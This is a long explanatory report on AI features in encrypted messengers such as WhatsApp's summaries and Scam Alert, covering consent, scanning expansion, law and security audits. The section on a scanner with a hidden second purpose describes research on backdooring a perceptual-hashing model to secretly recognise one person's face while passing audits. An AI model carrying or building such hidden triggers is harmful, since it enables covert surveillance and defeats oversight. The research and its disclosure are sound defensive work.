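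The answer also depends on who counts as a third party. Knodel and colleagues define a third party as anyone who is neither the sender nor an intended recipient of a message. If Ben asks a chatbot about the weather, its operator is not a third party to his question, because he addressed it to the chatbot, but if he attaches Amira's message, the operator is a third party to that message. Christakis and Swire argue in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that Meta has moved the "end" of the encryption from the recipient's phone into a sealed part of its own server. That fairly describes Incognito Chat, where Ben knowingly writes to an AI, but not an AI summary of Amira's message, because she chose Ben as the other end, not Meta's server.

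### The setups that Knodel and colleagues compare

Knodel and colleagues adopt the broad reading and base a test on it. They look at where the model runs, whether a server has to process readable text, whether encryption or hardware protects that text, and whether the model learns from more than one user's messages. The table gives their verdicts on the main setups.

| Where the AI model runs | Compatible with E2EE? | Why |
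|---|---|---|
| On the user's phone | Yes | Messages stay on the devices of the people in the chat |
| On an ordinary server | No | The operator can read the messages |
| On a server that computes on encrypted messages | Yes | The server never has the plaintext |
| In a TEE, as with Apple's Private Cloud Compute | No, though much better than an ordinary server | Hardware protects the plaintext, not encryption |
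| Anywhere, if many users' messages train one shared model | No | Strangers get answers that depend on those messages |

The third setup uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer. This would settle the argument if it were affordable. According to the March 2025 paper, Zama, a company that develops the technique, estimated that running an average-sized language model this way cost about $5,000 per word.

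For models that run on a server, the paper sets two conditions. Third parties must be unable to see or use the messages, or anything derived from them, without breaking encryption, and the company must use them only to answer the request of the user who sent them. Even if processing messages in a TEE meets the first condition, WhatsApp's web search does not, because a search query based on Amira's message leaves the TEE in plaintext.

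Scam Alert doesn't fully pass either. The warning itself is fine because the model runs on Ben's phone. But the phone also contributes to Meta's counts of warnings, and Knodel and colleagues give aggregate statistics as an example of a use that goes beyond the user's request. Those counts reveal almost nothing about Ben, yet they fail the same test as a readable upload of the whole chat. The test is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a feature does, and is more useful for showing exactly where the guarantee stops.

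### Why training a shared model fails

Encryption currently keeps Meta from mining WhatsApp chats for advertising or AI training, as Green points out in *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise* (A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, 2026). If Meta found a way around this and trained Meta AI on family chats, the model's parameters would depend partly on Amira's test result, and anyone could query the model.

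Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data almost word for word. Attackers can extract such passages or work out whether a particular text was in the data. Training a model on messages would violate the strict definition of E2EE even if the model never repeated them, because that definition bars outsiders from learning any function of a message.

Adding noise doesn't solve the problem. Differential privacy, which Meta uses for Scam Alert's counts, still lets one person's data affect the result slightly. E2EE allows no effect at all, so ε, the measure of privacy loss, would have to be 0. Amira's message then couldn't change how likely training was to produce any particular model, so training on it would be pointless.

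Knodel and colleagues reject the other common remedies for similar reasons. Removing sensitive details requires someone to decide what is sensitive, but encryption protects every message, whether it contains a diagnosis or a shopping list. In federated learning, each phone trains its own copy of the model and sends back only the changes. The messages stay on the phone, but the combined model still depends on them. Multi-party computation lets several parties train a model together without showing each other their data, but it has the same flaw. A phone can safely train a model on its owner's chats only if nobody outside those chats can use the model.

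Meta trained Scam Alert's model on conversations from encrypted chats that users had reported as scams. The narrow reading works better here because each of those users chose to hand over a particular conversation, much as Ben might paste one into ChatGPT, and a scam filter needs examples to train on.

### Why a sealed server isn't end-to-end encrypted

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that researchers have tried to crack for decades, and on software that applies the mathematics correctly. A TEE relies on the design of a chip, in which researchers keep finding flaws, and on nobody tampering with the chip between the factory and the data center. Because the two can fail for unrelated reasons, Knodel and colleagues call their guarantees "incomparable" and tell companies not to describe TEE features as E2EE. Some of the same researchers, including de Alfaro and Fábrega, write in the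 blog summary *AI Assistants* that TEEs greatly improve on readable processing but don't fulfill the security "contract" that encrypted apps give their users.

Green is willing to rank TEEs between encryption and ordinary servers, and he hoped that other companies would copy Apple. He welcomed the paper but didn't specify which of its conclusions he disagreed with. The two sides hardly differ on the engineering, but Green considers what to do if AI features are coming anyway, while Knodel and colleagues focus on what a company may call them.

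The "end-to-end encrypted" label matters because people choose apps by it. Knodel and colleagues sort apps into five categories. No major app is in the first, strict E2EE, because even Signal fetches link previews. They put Signal and WhatsApp in the second, for apps whose exceptions are small and avoidable. Zoom is in the third, where users have to turn on full E2EE. Telegram, which offers E2EE only for individual chats, is in the fourth, and apps without E2EE are in the fifth.

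An AI assistant processes too much text to count as a small exception. An app whose assistant isn't fully compatible with E2EE falls to the third category if the assistant is off by default or users can turn it off everywhere. The app falls to the fourth if the assistant is on by default and users can turn it off only in particular chats, and to the fifth if they can't turn it off at all.

Meta announced Private Processing a month after the paper came out. By the paper's rule, WhatsApp's optional summaries would put the app in the third category with Zoom. It would also be in that category if the optional summaries ran on a server where Meta's staff could read the messages. The categories reflect how much choice users have, but barely reflect how well the server protects them.

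### What companies should disclose and ask

Knodel and colleagues recommend that an app drop any unqualified claim to E2EE if a third party's AI uses the content of any conversation by default. A footnote beginning "Except when AI features are used" wouldn't be enough. Read literally, this rule doesn't apply to WhatsApp's summaries, which are off by default. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they expect every app in the third category or below to qualify its claims.

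In discussing Apple, the paper says companies should also inform people who have AI turned off. This recommendation would help Amira most, because her own settings don't show what Ben's are.

On consent, the paper recommends that AI features stay off until the user turns them on, in a separate step from accepting the app's terms. When asking for consent, the company should explain which data the feature uses and how that data is protected. Withdrawing consent should be as easy as giving it, and the company should ask again from time to time. WhatsApp's summaries meet the first condition. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, met it at launch in iOS 18.1, but within months, by iOS 18.3, it was on by default.

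The paper favors opt-in because people who do nothing keep the protection they had. That is true for Ben's own requests, but Amira can do nothing and still have her messages sent to a server. The paper says group consent needs careful thought but doesn't propose a procedure for it.

### One summary in a group of ten

Suppose the family group has ten members and Ben asks for a summary of his 140 unread messages. His phone sends Meta's TEE those messages, written by up to nine other people, including anything they wrote about people outside the group, such as a neighbor's divorce.

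Only Ben has agreed to this, and the others get no notice. If he had asked "@Meta AI" in the chat instead, everyone would have seen the question, including Meta, and EFF notes that Meta may use it for AI training. The group can therefore see when someone uses the less private feature, but not when someone uses the more private one.

An off-by-default setting protects Amira only if all nine other members leave it off. If each independently had a 10% chance of turning summaries on, the chance that at least one had done so would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. In a group of fifty, it would be over 99%.

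Telling the group that an AI is present may not be enough. Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, describe Liv, an AI agent with its own name, picture and phone number. Borges built it and put it in his WhatsApp and Signal groups for two months, then interviewed twelve of the people who had met it there. One friend was hurt that Liv hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby. She had accepted Liv as a member of the group, but nobody had explained to her that the photo was now in a memory store belonging to Borges.

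Borges and Gill conclude that agreeing to an agent's presence is different from agreeing to let it process everyone's messages. Their evidence, which they call preliminary, comes from one man's friends and an agent he built. That agent, Liv, also kept what it received, which Private Processing doesn't. But the friends knew Liv was there, while Amira isn't told when someone summarizes her messages.

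Requiring all ten members to agree would let any one of them block a feature that Ben may need. WhatsApp could instead show a notice that someone in the group has summaries turned on, without naming the person. It could also let Amira exclude her own messages from summaries. Ben's phone assembles the request, so it could leave hers out and label the summary as incomplete. He would have to read her messages himself, which seems a small burden.

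### What Advanced Chat Privacy stops

For now, Amira's main way to refuse is Advanced Chat Privacy. When it is on, nobody, including the person who turned it on, can use AI to summarize the chat, according to heise online's *Meta is working on chat summaries and more privacy protection for WhatsApp*. The setting also stops members from exporting the chat and their phones from automatically saving its photos and videos.

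WhatsApp's *Introducing Advanced Chat Privacy* (2025) overstates the setting's protection when it promises greater confidence that "no one can take what is being said outside the chat". Members can still forward single messages, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp announced the Advanced Chat Privacy feature as enhanced protection*. They can also take screenshots and save media by hand, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Adds Advanced Chat Privacy to Blocks Chat Exports and Auto-Downloads* (2025). If screenshots still work, the setting presumably doesn't stop Siri or Gemini from reading the screen either.

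The setting is also easy to undo. EFF explains that it is off by default and that any member can turn it on or off, which leaves a notice in the chat. If Amira turned it on, Ben could turn it off, get his summary and turn it on again. She would see that he had changed the setting but couldn't prevent it. A group's administrator can allow only administrators to change the setting, but then Amira depends on them. In a chat between two people, neither person can lock it.

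One of Meta's principles for Private Processing is that people "must be able to prevent messages from being used for AI features" in their most sensitive chats. A setting that the other person in the chat can reverse doesn't fully meet that principle.

Having to ask for protection also draws attention to the need for it. If Amira turns the setting on just before she shares her test result, she tells nine relatives that something sensitive is coming. Ordinary E2EE avoids this because it covers every chat and nobody has to explain why they want it. In a conference abstract, Knodel and colleagues say the greatest risk is that E2EE will stop being a baseline and become "merely a bonus feature" that companies routinely give up for convenience.

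### What privacy law says about consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets a high standard for consent but doesn't always require it. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it. But consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. Companies often prefer another, "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own purposes against people's rights.

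Ben can't consent for Amira. Knodel and colleagues note that consent is legally one person's permission, which nobody can give for someone else without legal authority to represent them. Meta would need another legal ground for using the other nine members' words. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, stressed that transparency and users' reasonable expectations matter when a company relies on legitimate interests as its legal ground.

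Amira could argue that people who write in an encrypted app don't expect the app owner's servers to process their words. Meta could answer that no person sees the words and that it keeps nothing afterwards. Processing her test result would be harder for Meta to justify, because the GDPR has stricter rules for health data, and legitimate interests alone don't satisfy them.

The older ePrivacy Directive requires consent for intercepting private communications or accessing information stored on someone's device. Knodel and colleagues were unsure whether it covers apps such as WhatsApp. The EU's interim scanning rules suggest that it does, because they give messaging apps an exemption that the apps wouldn't need if the directive didn't apply to them. The European Commission proposed a replacement that would have explicitly covered these apps, but withdrew it in February 2025.

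The regulatory disputes the paper reviews, which run up to March 2025, mostly concerned training on public posts. X, for example, had used a pre-ticked box to collect consent for training its chatbot Grok. Ireland's regulator took the company to court in August 2024, and X agreed to stop using the posts.

A chain letter warned that Meta AI could open private WhatsApp chats unless group administrators turned on Advanced Chat Privacy. Germany's federal data protection authority confirmed that neither WhatsApp nor Meta AI can read private messages, according to tünews' *Meta AI Cannot Access WhatsApp Chats* (2026). This doesn't settle whose agreement Meta needs when a group member asks for a summary.

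In the United States, companies generally need only give notice and let people leave. Courts often treat continued use of an app as consent to its terms, though some states require more for sensitive data. Consumer protection law is stronger than these consent rules, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can pursue companies for misleading claims. Zoom settled with the FTC after advertising end-to-end encryption that it didn't provide on all calls. Knodel and colleagues infer from such cases that an app advertising end-to-end encryption must apply it throughout, turn it on by default and meet industry standards.

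This approach suits Amira better than consent does. She never agreed to the AI feature, but WhatsApp made her the same promise it made Ben, and that promise can mislead her whatever Ben has agreed to. She would still need a regulator to take up the case, and the FTC can choose which cases to pursue. Green advises people not to expect the law to protect them. He predicts that American companies will bury consent in their terms of service and that Europe will "invent a new type of cookie banner".

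### How well people understand the explanations

Both the law and the paper's recommendations rely on people being able to understand what a company tells them. McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, tested this for TEEs in two surveys of 966 people in total. They wrote twelve short explanations, some technical and some plain, and asked true-or-false questions about them. The participants imagined buying a smart home device or joining a medical study that would collect their personal data.

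Plain explanations that named a specific attack a TEE prevents worked best. People usually answered correctly when the text stated the fact, but struggled when they had to infer it. Even the explanations that improved understanding barely changed how willing people were to use the technology or how safe they felt. An earlier study of home devices found that people who understood TEEs were more comfortable sharing data, but its questions were about specific conditions for sharing, whereas McCall and colleagues asked about safety in general.

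Neither study covered messengers, where the data often belongs to someone else, but the trouble people had with inference is still a warning for WhatsApp. Amira would have to work out from "summaries are optional" that each of the other nine members has that option and can use it on her messages. If WhatsApp wants her to know that, it will probably have to tell her explicitly.

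## Could a feature that warns the user be made to report the user?

WhatsApp can explain what Scam Alert does now, but Meta can change the feature later, and a government might order it to. Many security researchers argue that once software on a phone can pick out one kind of message, governments will want it to pick out other kinds and report them. If they are right, people who turn on a helpful warning are also making it easier to build a system that reports them.

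### The expansion argument

Fourteen cryptographers and security researchers set out this argument in detail five years ago. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, were writing about client-side scanning on behalf of governments, and they reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A scanner on a phone can examine everything stored there, including notes and photos that the owner never meant to send. A scanner on a company's server can examine only what people upload.
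2. Changing the target takes little work. Only a policy decision limits the scanner to illegal images, and a software update could extend it to text, voice or video.
3. Once the scanner exists, governments and courts will want it to find other things, such as terrorist material, intimate pictures shared without consent or pirated films.
4. Some governments can force the company to comply.
5. Users can't tell when the target changes, because the company can't publish illegal images or risk exposing them through a model trained on them.

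They conclude that only the law would then protect people from misuse, which they call "a very dangerous place to be".

It is fairly clear that a company could retarget a scanner. Whether governments will insist on it is less certain, and the record is mixed. China ordered that new PCs from 2009 include software called Green Dam, supposedly to block pornography. The software also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. Green notes that in Britain, one proposed amendment to a scanning law covered pictures of migrants crossing the Channel in small boats.

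But antivirus programs have searched people's files for decades, using lists that their makers update remotely, and they still mostly serve the people who install them. As contrary evidence, Abelson and colleagues mention only "concerns" that one vendor had covert ties to an intelligence service. They also expected the European Union to push for scanning that covered terrorism and organized crime as well as child abuse, but EU lawmakers have since retreated from compulsory scanning of encrypted chats. Scanning is easy to expand, but these cases show that expansion isn't inevitable.

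Scam Alert doesn't fit neatly into the argument of Abelson and colleagues, who contrast scanners with antivirus programs and ad blockers, which protect the user. They also say their analysis holds no matter whom a scanner notifies, even if it only asks the phone's owner to reconsider. Scam Alert works for its user as an antivirus program does, but it also checks private messages with a model that Meta can replace.

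### What a police report would require

Suppose Ben is selling his car and messages Carla, a buyer who hasn't saved his number. He asks for a deposit that day because other people are interested. The Scam Alert model on Carla's phone detects that his message resembles a known scam and shows her a warning. She remembers that she contacted him first, so she carries on, and Ben never finds out about the warning.

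Suppose a law requires the same feature to report to the police. Carla's phone would send Ben's message and number to WhatsApp, which would pass them to a fraud unit. Ben's settings would make no difference, because the model runs on Carla's phone. The feature would therefore first report people who write to its users. To report Carla, it would also have to check the messages she sends.

| What changes | Scam Alert now | As a police report | What Meta would have to alter | Would Meta's public log show it? |
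|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Likely scams from people outside the user's contacts | Whatever the law names | The model, unless the target is still fraud | Yes, as a new version |
| Recipient of the result | Carla | WhatsApp, then the police | The app | No |
| Default setting | Off until Carla turns it on | On for everyone | The app | No |
| Notice to the user | A warning on the screen | None | The app | No |

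If the police want reports of fraud, the model can stay as it is. The log would show no change, because Meta describes logging models and server software, not the app. Much of the reporting route already exists. When Carla reports a chat by hand, WhatsApp can receive messages from it, and the new version would send them without asking her.

Someone who reverse-engineered the new app would probably find the change, and Carla might notice that she could no longer turn the feature off. Meta would therefore struggle to make the change secretly for all its users. If a law required Meta to make it openly, the log would not prevent that.

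### New weights or a new question

Changing the target is harder with a small model like Scam Alert's. The model has learned to recognize scams, and its score covers only that. To make it look for tax evasion, Meta would have to collect examples of people discussing tax evasion, train new weights, test them and send them to every phone. Researchers would find each version in the log and could test it.

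Making a general language model report the user might take only a new instruction. Someone could give it Ben's chats and ask whether they mention income he may not have declared. The weights would stay the same, so a log of weights would not record the change.

In 2021, Abelson and colleagues described working out the topic and intent of large amounts of text as a hard problem. Europol, the EU's police agency, was searching for some 5,000 words in several languages, including slang for drugs and guns. The researchers pointed out that searching everyone's phones for such a list would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers. A modern language model removes this obstacle because it can usually tell a novelist writing about guns from a dealer selling them. That makes scanning private text more useful to the police and more tempting to order.

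An instruction alone isn't enough, since the model also needs access to the messages, a trigger for the question and a way to send out the answer. Private Processing controls some of this. A new system prompt would create a new log entry, although outsiders couldn't read it. But an altered version of WhatsApp could send Ben's messages to the sealed server with an extra question attached, as if he had asked it himself. This wouldn't change the server's software, so it wouldn't create a new log entry.

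### Who may question the assistant

Green worries most about general assistants. He thinks lawmakers don't yet have the scanning they want partly because software that can securely analyze private data is hard to build, and partly because companies have resisted building it. Companies are now building it voluntarily for AI agents. An agent that can find a restaurant booking in Ben's messages could also tell the police whether he has written anything hateful in his notes or seems to be cheating on his taxes.

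Green suggests police could even describe this as protecting privacy, because no officer would read through Ben's papers and police would hear only about people who had probably broken the law. He thinks that once a capable agent is on the phone, what matters is "who is given access to talk to it", not whether the model runs there or on a sealed server. He hopes society will make the right political choice but says he isn't confident it will.

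Green is right that running a model locally doesn't determine whom it works for, but where an assistant runs still affects how hard it is to misuse. If it runs entirely on Ben's phone, someone has to get the question onto the phone and the answer off it, which requires an update, a hack or physical access to the phone. If the vendor's servers handle his requests, part of that route already exists.

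The simplest way to get at Ben's messages may be through his phone. An officer with a warrant and the unlocked phone could ask the assistant to find every message about money, without changing any software. Police can already search a phone they have seized, but the assistant would let them search faster, and perhaps search more phones.

### Apple's plan to match photos

Apple came closest to building a reporting system on its users' phones. In August 2021, alongside its nudity warnings for children, it announced plans for a separate system that would check photos for known CSAM and was designed from the start to report people.

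Before uploading a photo to iCloud Photos, an iPhone would compute the photo's perceptual hash, which still matches if the image is resized. The phone would compare this hash with those of known abuse images, using cryptography that hid the result from the phone itself. Apple could detect matches only once there were about 30. Its server would then decrypt low-resolution copies of the matching photos, check them with a second, secret hash, and pass them to an Apple employee for review.

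Apple also planned to use one worldwide list and to include an image only if child protection organizations in two jurisdictions had supplied it. The company said it would refuse any government's demand to add other material.

Abelson and colleagues praised Apple for publishing the design but pointed out that the company could change each of these safeguards. It could lower the threshold of 30, drop the two-jurisdiction rule in one country or scan photos that the user wasn't uploading. Even with the rule in place, two friendly governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could submit the same list. The researchers also doubted that Apple would always refuse government demands, because it had moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centers under a state-owned company's control and removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store.

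The technology had problems too. Outsiders took barely two weeks to extract the hash function, called NeuralHash, from an existing version of iOS. Within 48 hours of its publication, people had made harmless-looking pictures whose hashes matched those of other images. Someone could have used such pictures to set off false alarms on another person's phone.

Apple paused the plan and then abandoned it in 2022. The next year it told a child safety group that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance, so it had come to accept much of the argument that scanning could expand. Apple kept the nudity warnings, which send it no reports.

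### A scanner with a hidden second purpose

Abelson and colleagues mostly warn that someone could change a scanner after its release. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023), Jain, Creţu and colleagues tested whether the scanner's maker could hide a second target in it from the start. They built an image-matching model that could also recognize one person's face.

The imagined attacker supplies the hashing model to messaging companies, perhaps under a government mandate. The attacker can also add a few images to the list of illegal pictures and see whatever the system flags. The attacker wants to find new photos of a particular person, such as a dissident, on other people's phones.

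The researchers began with the design that won a Facebook competition for detecting copied images. It turns each picture into 256 numbers, and training makes the numbers similar for edited copies of the same picture. For the hidden purpose, the researchers also trained the model to produce similar numbers for different photos of the target. They trained it to keep photos of other people apart so that it wouldn't become a general face recognition system, which an auditor might notice.

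They trained ten ordinary models and ten with a hidden purpose. Each model with a hidden purpose targeted a different person from a public collection of face photos. For each target, they used 100 photos in training and kept others for the test. The table shows median results.

| Measure | Ordinary models | Models with a hidden target |
|---|---|---|
| Copied images found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Matches that were real copies | 90.2% | 90.7% |
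| New photos of the target found | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Harmless images flagged per million by the whole system | 2,873 | 2,774 |

The hidden purpose did not make the models noticeably worse at their official job, and the total number of false alarms hardly changed. A company that checked only these figures would have no reason to suspect anything.

The attacker still has to add the target to the list of illegal images without using an obvious portrait. Jain and colleagues found that one entry was often enough, because the model gave all the target's photos similar hashes. They slightly altered an unrelated picture until its hash matched the average hash of the target's photos. They used pictures of dogs in place of illegal images, and the altered versions looked almost identical to the originals. In a real attack, an auditor would see just another illegal image on the list.

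A single model could also search for all ten people, but it then found only 51.3% of their new photos. Performance fell sharply with fewer than 50 training photos of a target, which would protect some people who avoid cameras.

The results varied a good deal between targets, and typically only about half of the photos the models identified as the target showed that person. That might not bother an intelligence agency, which could have someone check the matches.

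An auditor who had photos of the target could detect the second purpose by running them through the model and seeing that it flagged far too many, and Jain and colleagues don't claim otherwise. But the auditor would have to guess whom to test for. A transparency log wouldn't help with that, because it would correctly show that everyone had received the same model.

The experiment shows what a dishonest supplier could do with image matching, but not that anyone has done it. A scam model might hide a similar trigger, such as a politician's name, but in Scam Alert a match only puts a puzzling warning on Carla's screen. The attacker learns almost nothing unless the result leaves her phone, so a hidden trigger becomes much more dangerous once reporting is automatic.

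### Britain's order to Apple

Britain has a broad legal power to order companies to change their systems. Under Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a *technical capability notice*, which requires a company to be able to help when it later receives a warrant or similar demand. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. A notice can require a company to remove encryption it has applied, or to act outside Britain.

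Section 255 of the same act forbids the company to reveal that it has received a notice unless the minister gives permission. A notice expires after two years if the government doesn't renew it or add to it.

The government used this power against Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the user's devices. That data includes backups, which can contain copies of chats. In February 2025, the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to keep access to the data. Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain that month and challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases.

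Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but the Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order in September. Apple's first claim ended because circumstances had changed, and the company brought a second in July 2026, according to the tribunal's judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The judgment quotes a letter from two members of the US Congress, who wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

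On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. A government spokesperson said that Apple has helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a hearing on that in the first half of 2027. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, Apple argues that the act can't regulate which security services a company offers and that the notice interferes with human rights more than its aim requires. As of late November, new users in Britain still couldn't turn on Advanced Data Protection. Existing users would eventually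 have to turn it off, but Apple had set no deadline.

Nothing public suggests that the notice covers Siri or any other AI feature. A notice also has to support warrants and similar demands, so it would be better suited to ordering a search of one suspect's chats through an assistant than to imposing a general duty to report scams. No one has tested whether a notice could require a company to repurpose an AI model.

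The case does show that a government can keep such an order officially secret for almost two years, but the resulting change would be harder to hide. Green argues in *Three questions about Apple, encryption, and the U.K* that a separate British version of Apple's software would lead people to take it apart and ask why it was different. The same would apply to a British version of Scam Alert's model, which Meta would have to enter in its log even if the law forbade it to explain why.

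### What American law can compel

American law is less clear. The government's main tool is the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that help them carry out their other powers. In 2016, the FBI used it to obtain an order for Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, arguing that compliance would endanger everyone's phones. The government dropped the case after finding another way in, so no appeals court decided whether courts can use the act to force a company to write such software, and the question is still open.

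A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires phone and broadband carriers to make wiretaps possible. It doesn't generally cover messaging apps, and even a carrier doesn't have to decrypt messages if it has no key.

An order to search everyone's chats would also face a constitutional obstacle. Abelson and colleagues state that bulk surveillance of the content of domestic communications would violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. An order backed by a warrant to search one suspect's chats would be easier to defend, and the government could say that it wanted Meta to use an existing feature.

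### Duties to report dangerous chats

Legislators can also require an AI company to report what it learns. Existing duties mostly apply only once a company knows about something. American providers must report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children when they become aware of it, but federal law doesn't require them to look for it. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities if they become aware of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Whether this covers chatbot conversations depends on whether the chatbot counts as a hosting service.

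California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing social relationships, is more cautious. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without identifying anyone. These reports are more like Scam Alert's anonymous totals than a police report about a particular user.

Lawsuits may do more to increase reporting. If the families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting win, AI companies will have a strong financial reason to report more users to the police, whether or not a statute requires it.

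None of this gives Meta much to report from Incognito Chat, which it can't read. A legislature that found this unacceptable could require the classifiers inside the sealed server to report serious cases. The main change would be to send their results to Meta with a way to identify the user. The new server software would have to appear in the log, and Meta would have to undo much of the work it has done to avoid knowing who is asking.

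### How much an existing feature matters

Companies can reply that a government determined to scan messages doesn't need Scam Alert. The European Commission proposed compulsory scanning in 2022, before messengers had AI assistants, and Britain's order to Apple concerned backups. Parliament could still require a scanner even if Meta removed every AI feature from WhatsApp.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI features give governments the power to demand scanning, but the features can still make a demand cheaper to carry out and harder to resist. British ministers must consider a notice's technical feasibility and likely cost before issuing it. American courts consider whether an order under the All Writs Act would burden the company unreasonably. A company that already runs a suitable model on millions of phones will find it harder to argue that complying is impossible or too expensive.

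Expense also limits surveillance. Abelson and colleagues note that the average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, which encourages investigators to reserve them for serious cases. Asking an assistant one more question would cost almost nothing.

Nobody seems to have measured how much work an existing feature saves a government that wants to have users reported, and the amount probably varies a lot between features. Scam Alert saves relatively little, because a company of Meta's size could train another small classifier fairly easily. The harder parts would be passing the law, handling the reports and dealing with the mistakes. A system assistant saves much more, because the vendor has already built a general model, given it access to many apps and persuaded people to leave it on.

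The political effect could be larger than the technical one. A minister could point to Scam Alert and ask why a phone that can detect fraud doesn't report it to the police. Meta could answer that Carla chose the warning and that nobody else receives it, but this answer works only while both remain true.

Good design can also make misuse harder. Scam Alert's log and anonymous downloads make it difficult to give one person a special model, a protection that a hastily built government scanner might lack. Meta could log every release of the app as well as the model. Researchers could then check for changes to who receives the warning, the default setting and the notice, which the present log doesn't cover.

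## Can outsiders check what the AI does?

Even if Meta logged every release of WhatsApp, each entry would be only the fingerprint of a program. Someone would still have to get hold of the program, work out what it does and confirm that phones or servers really run it. Ben can't do this before he asks for a summary, so he depends on people who can. They would need to establish four things:

1. The software that the company has published or logged is the software that runs.
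2. Everyone gets the same version.
3. That version does only what the company claims.
4. If the company changed it, somebody would notice.

Much of the public evidence concerns Private Processing, because Meta paid two security firms to look for flaws in it before launch.

### Two reviews before launch

*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes NCC Group's review of WhatsApp's message summaries. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter review by Trail of Bits, another security firm. Both teams could read source code that Meta does not make public.

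| | Bakos Lang and colleagues | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | NCC Group | Trail of Bits |
| Effort | 115 person-days | 12 engineer-weeks, plus five days checking fixes |
| Method | Mostly reading source code, with some tests on development systems | Reading source code and attacking real machines |
| Left out | Services run by Cloudflare, Fastly, AMD and NVIDIA; outside code libraries | Physical attacks; the other companies' software; a full analysis of the open-source Llama software |
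| Problems found | 21 | 28, eight of them of high severity |
| Fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | None | 4, including two of high severity |
| Left as they were | 5, all minor | 8, all minor |

The reviews confirmed a good deal of what Meta says. Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could see messages during processing or that the servers kept them afterwards. Bakos Lang and colleagues read the relevant code in both phone apps and confirmed that only the user can start a summary. They also listed what the phone sent when a user did so, which Amira would have had great trouble finding out for herself. It sent the text of the messages, the senders' names, the phone's country setting and, on Android, the captions of pictures and videos. It did not send the pictures themselves or messages that had already disappeared.

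*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, Trail of Bits' blog post about the review, says that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. The firm's own report, however, lists two high-severity problems as only partly resolved. Perhaps what remained of them no longer put messages at risk, but "patched" still slightly overstates the fixes.

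The bigger limitation is that both reviews are old. They ended about a year before Meta announced Incognito Chat, and Meta has revised its white paper twice since. Both teams examined software that Meta was still writing, and NCC Group warned that the launch version might differ. Trail of Bits asked for further reviews as the system matured, including a review of the checks on NVIDIA's chips, which were incomplete at the time. Meta now says those checks are part of every startup, but the 2025 reviews were done too early to show whether they work.

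### What a valid attestation can leave out

An attestation covers only the software that the processor fingerprints when a TEE starts. Anything that enters the machine another way can change how the software behaves without changing the fingerprint.

Trail of Bits found that Meta's system read some configuration files after the processor had taken the fingerprint. A malicious insider could have used a standard Linux setting in those files to make a program load extra code when it started, and that code could have copied every message to another server. Ben's phone would still have found the fingerprint in the log and sent his family's messages. Meta now rejects this setting and restricts what the files can contain.

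At startup, the server gives the TEE a description of the hardware, which created a similar vulnerability. An attacker who controlled the server could have listed an invented device with permission to read protected memory, and the TEE would have granted it access. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the server could also give the TEE extra network connections, through which private data could leak. Meta fixed both vulnerabilities.

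An attestation also has to be recent. Ben's phone now sends a random number that the attestation must include, but Meta's system lacked this check when Trail of Bits examined it. An attacker who broke into one TEE could have stolen its attestation and keys, set up a fake server anywhere and shown phones the same attestation indefinitely. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that nothing checked the age of the proof that software was in the log, so an attacker could have kept running an old version with a known security hole.

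WhatsApp also relied on the processor's firmware, its built-in software, to report which security patches it had. Compromised firmware could have reported a newer patch level than it had, and researchers had already shown how to extract encryption keys from some older versions. The app now reads the patch level from a certificate signed by AMD.

Meta fixed all these problems before launch, but in each case the phone would have accepted the attestation and the log would have looked normal. The reviewers found the flaws because they could read the source code and tamper with the machines, which someone watching only the log could not do. Trail of Bits considers the flaws gaps in Meta's implementation, not proof that TEEs can't work, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

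### If somebody opens the server

Better software offers less protection against someone with physical access to the chips. AMD's technology isn't designed to stop an attacker who tampers with the memory or measures the processor's physical behavior, and Hess and colleagues didn't try such attacks.

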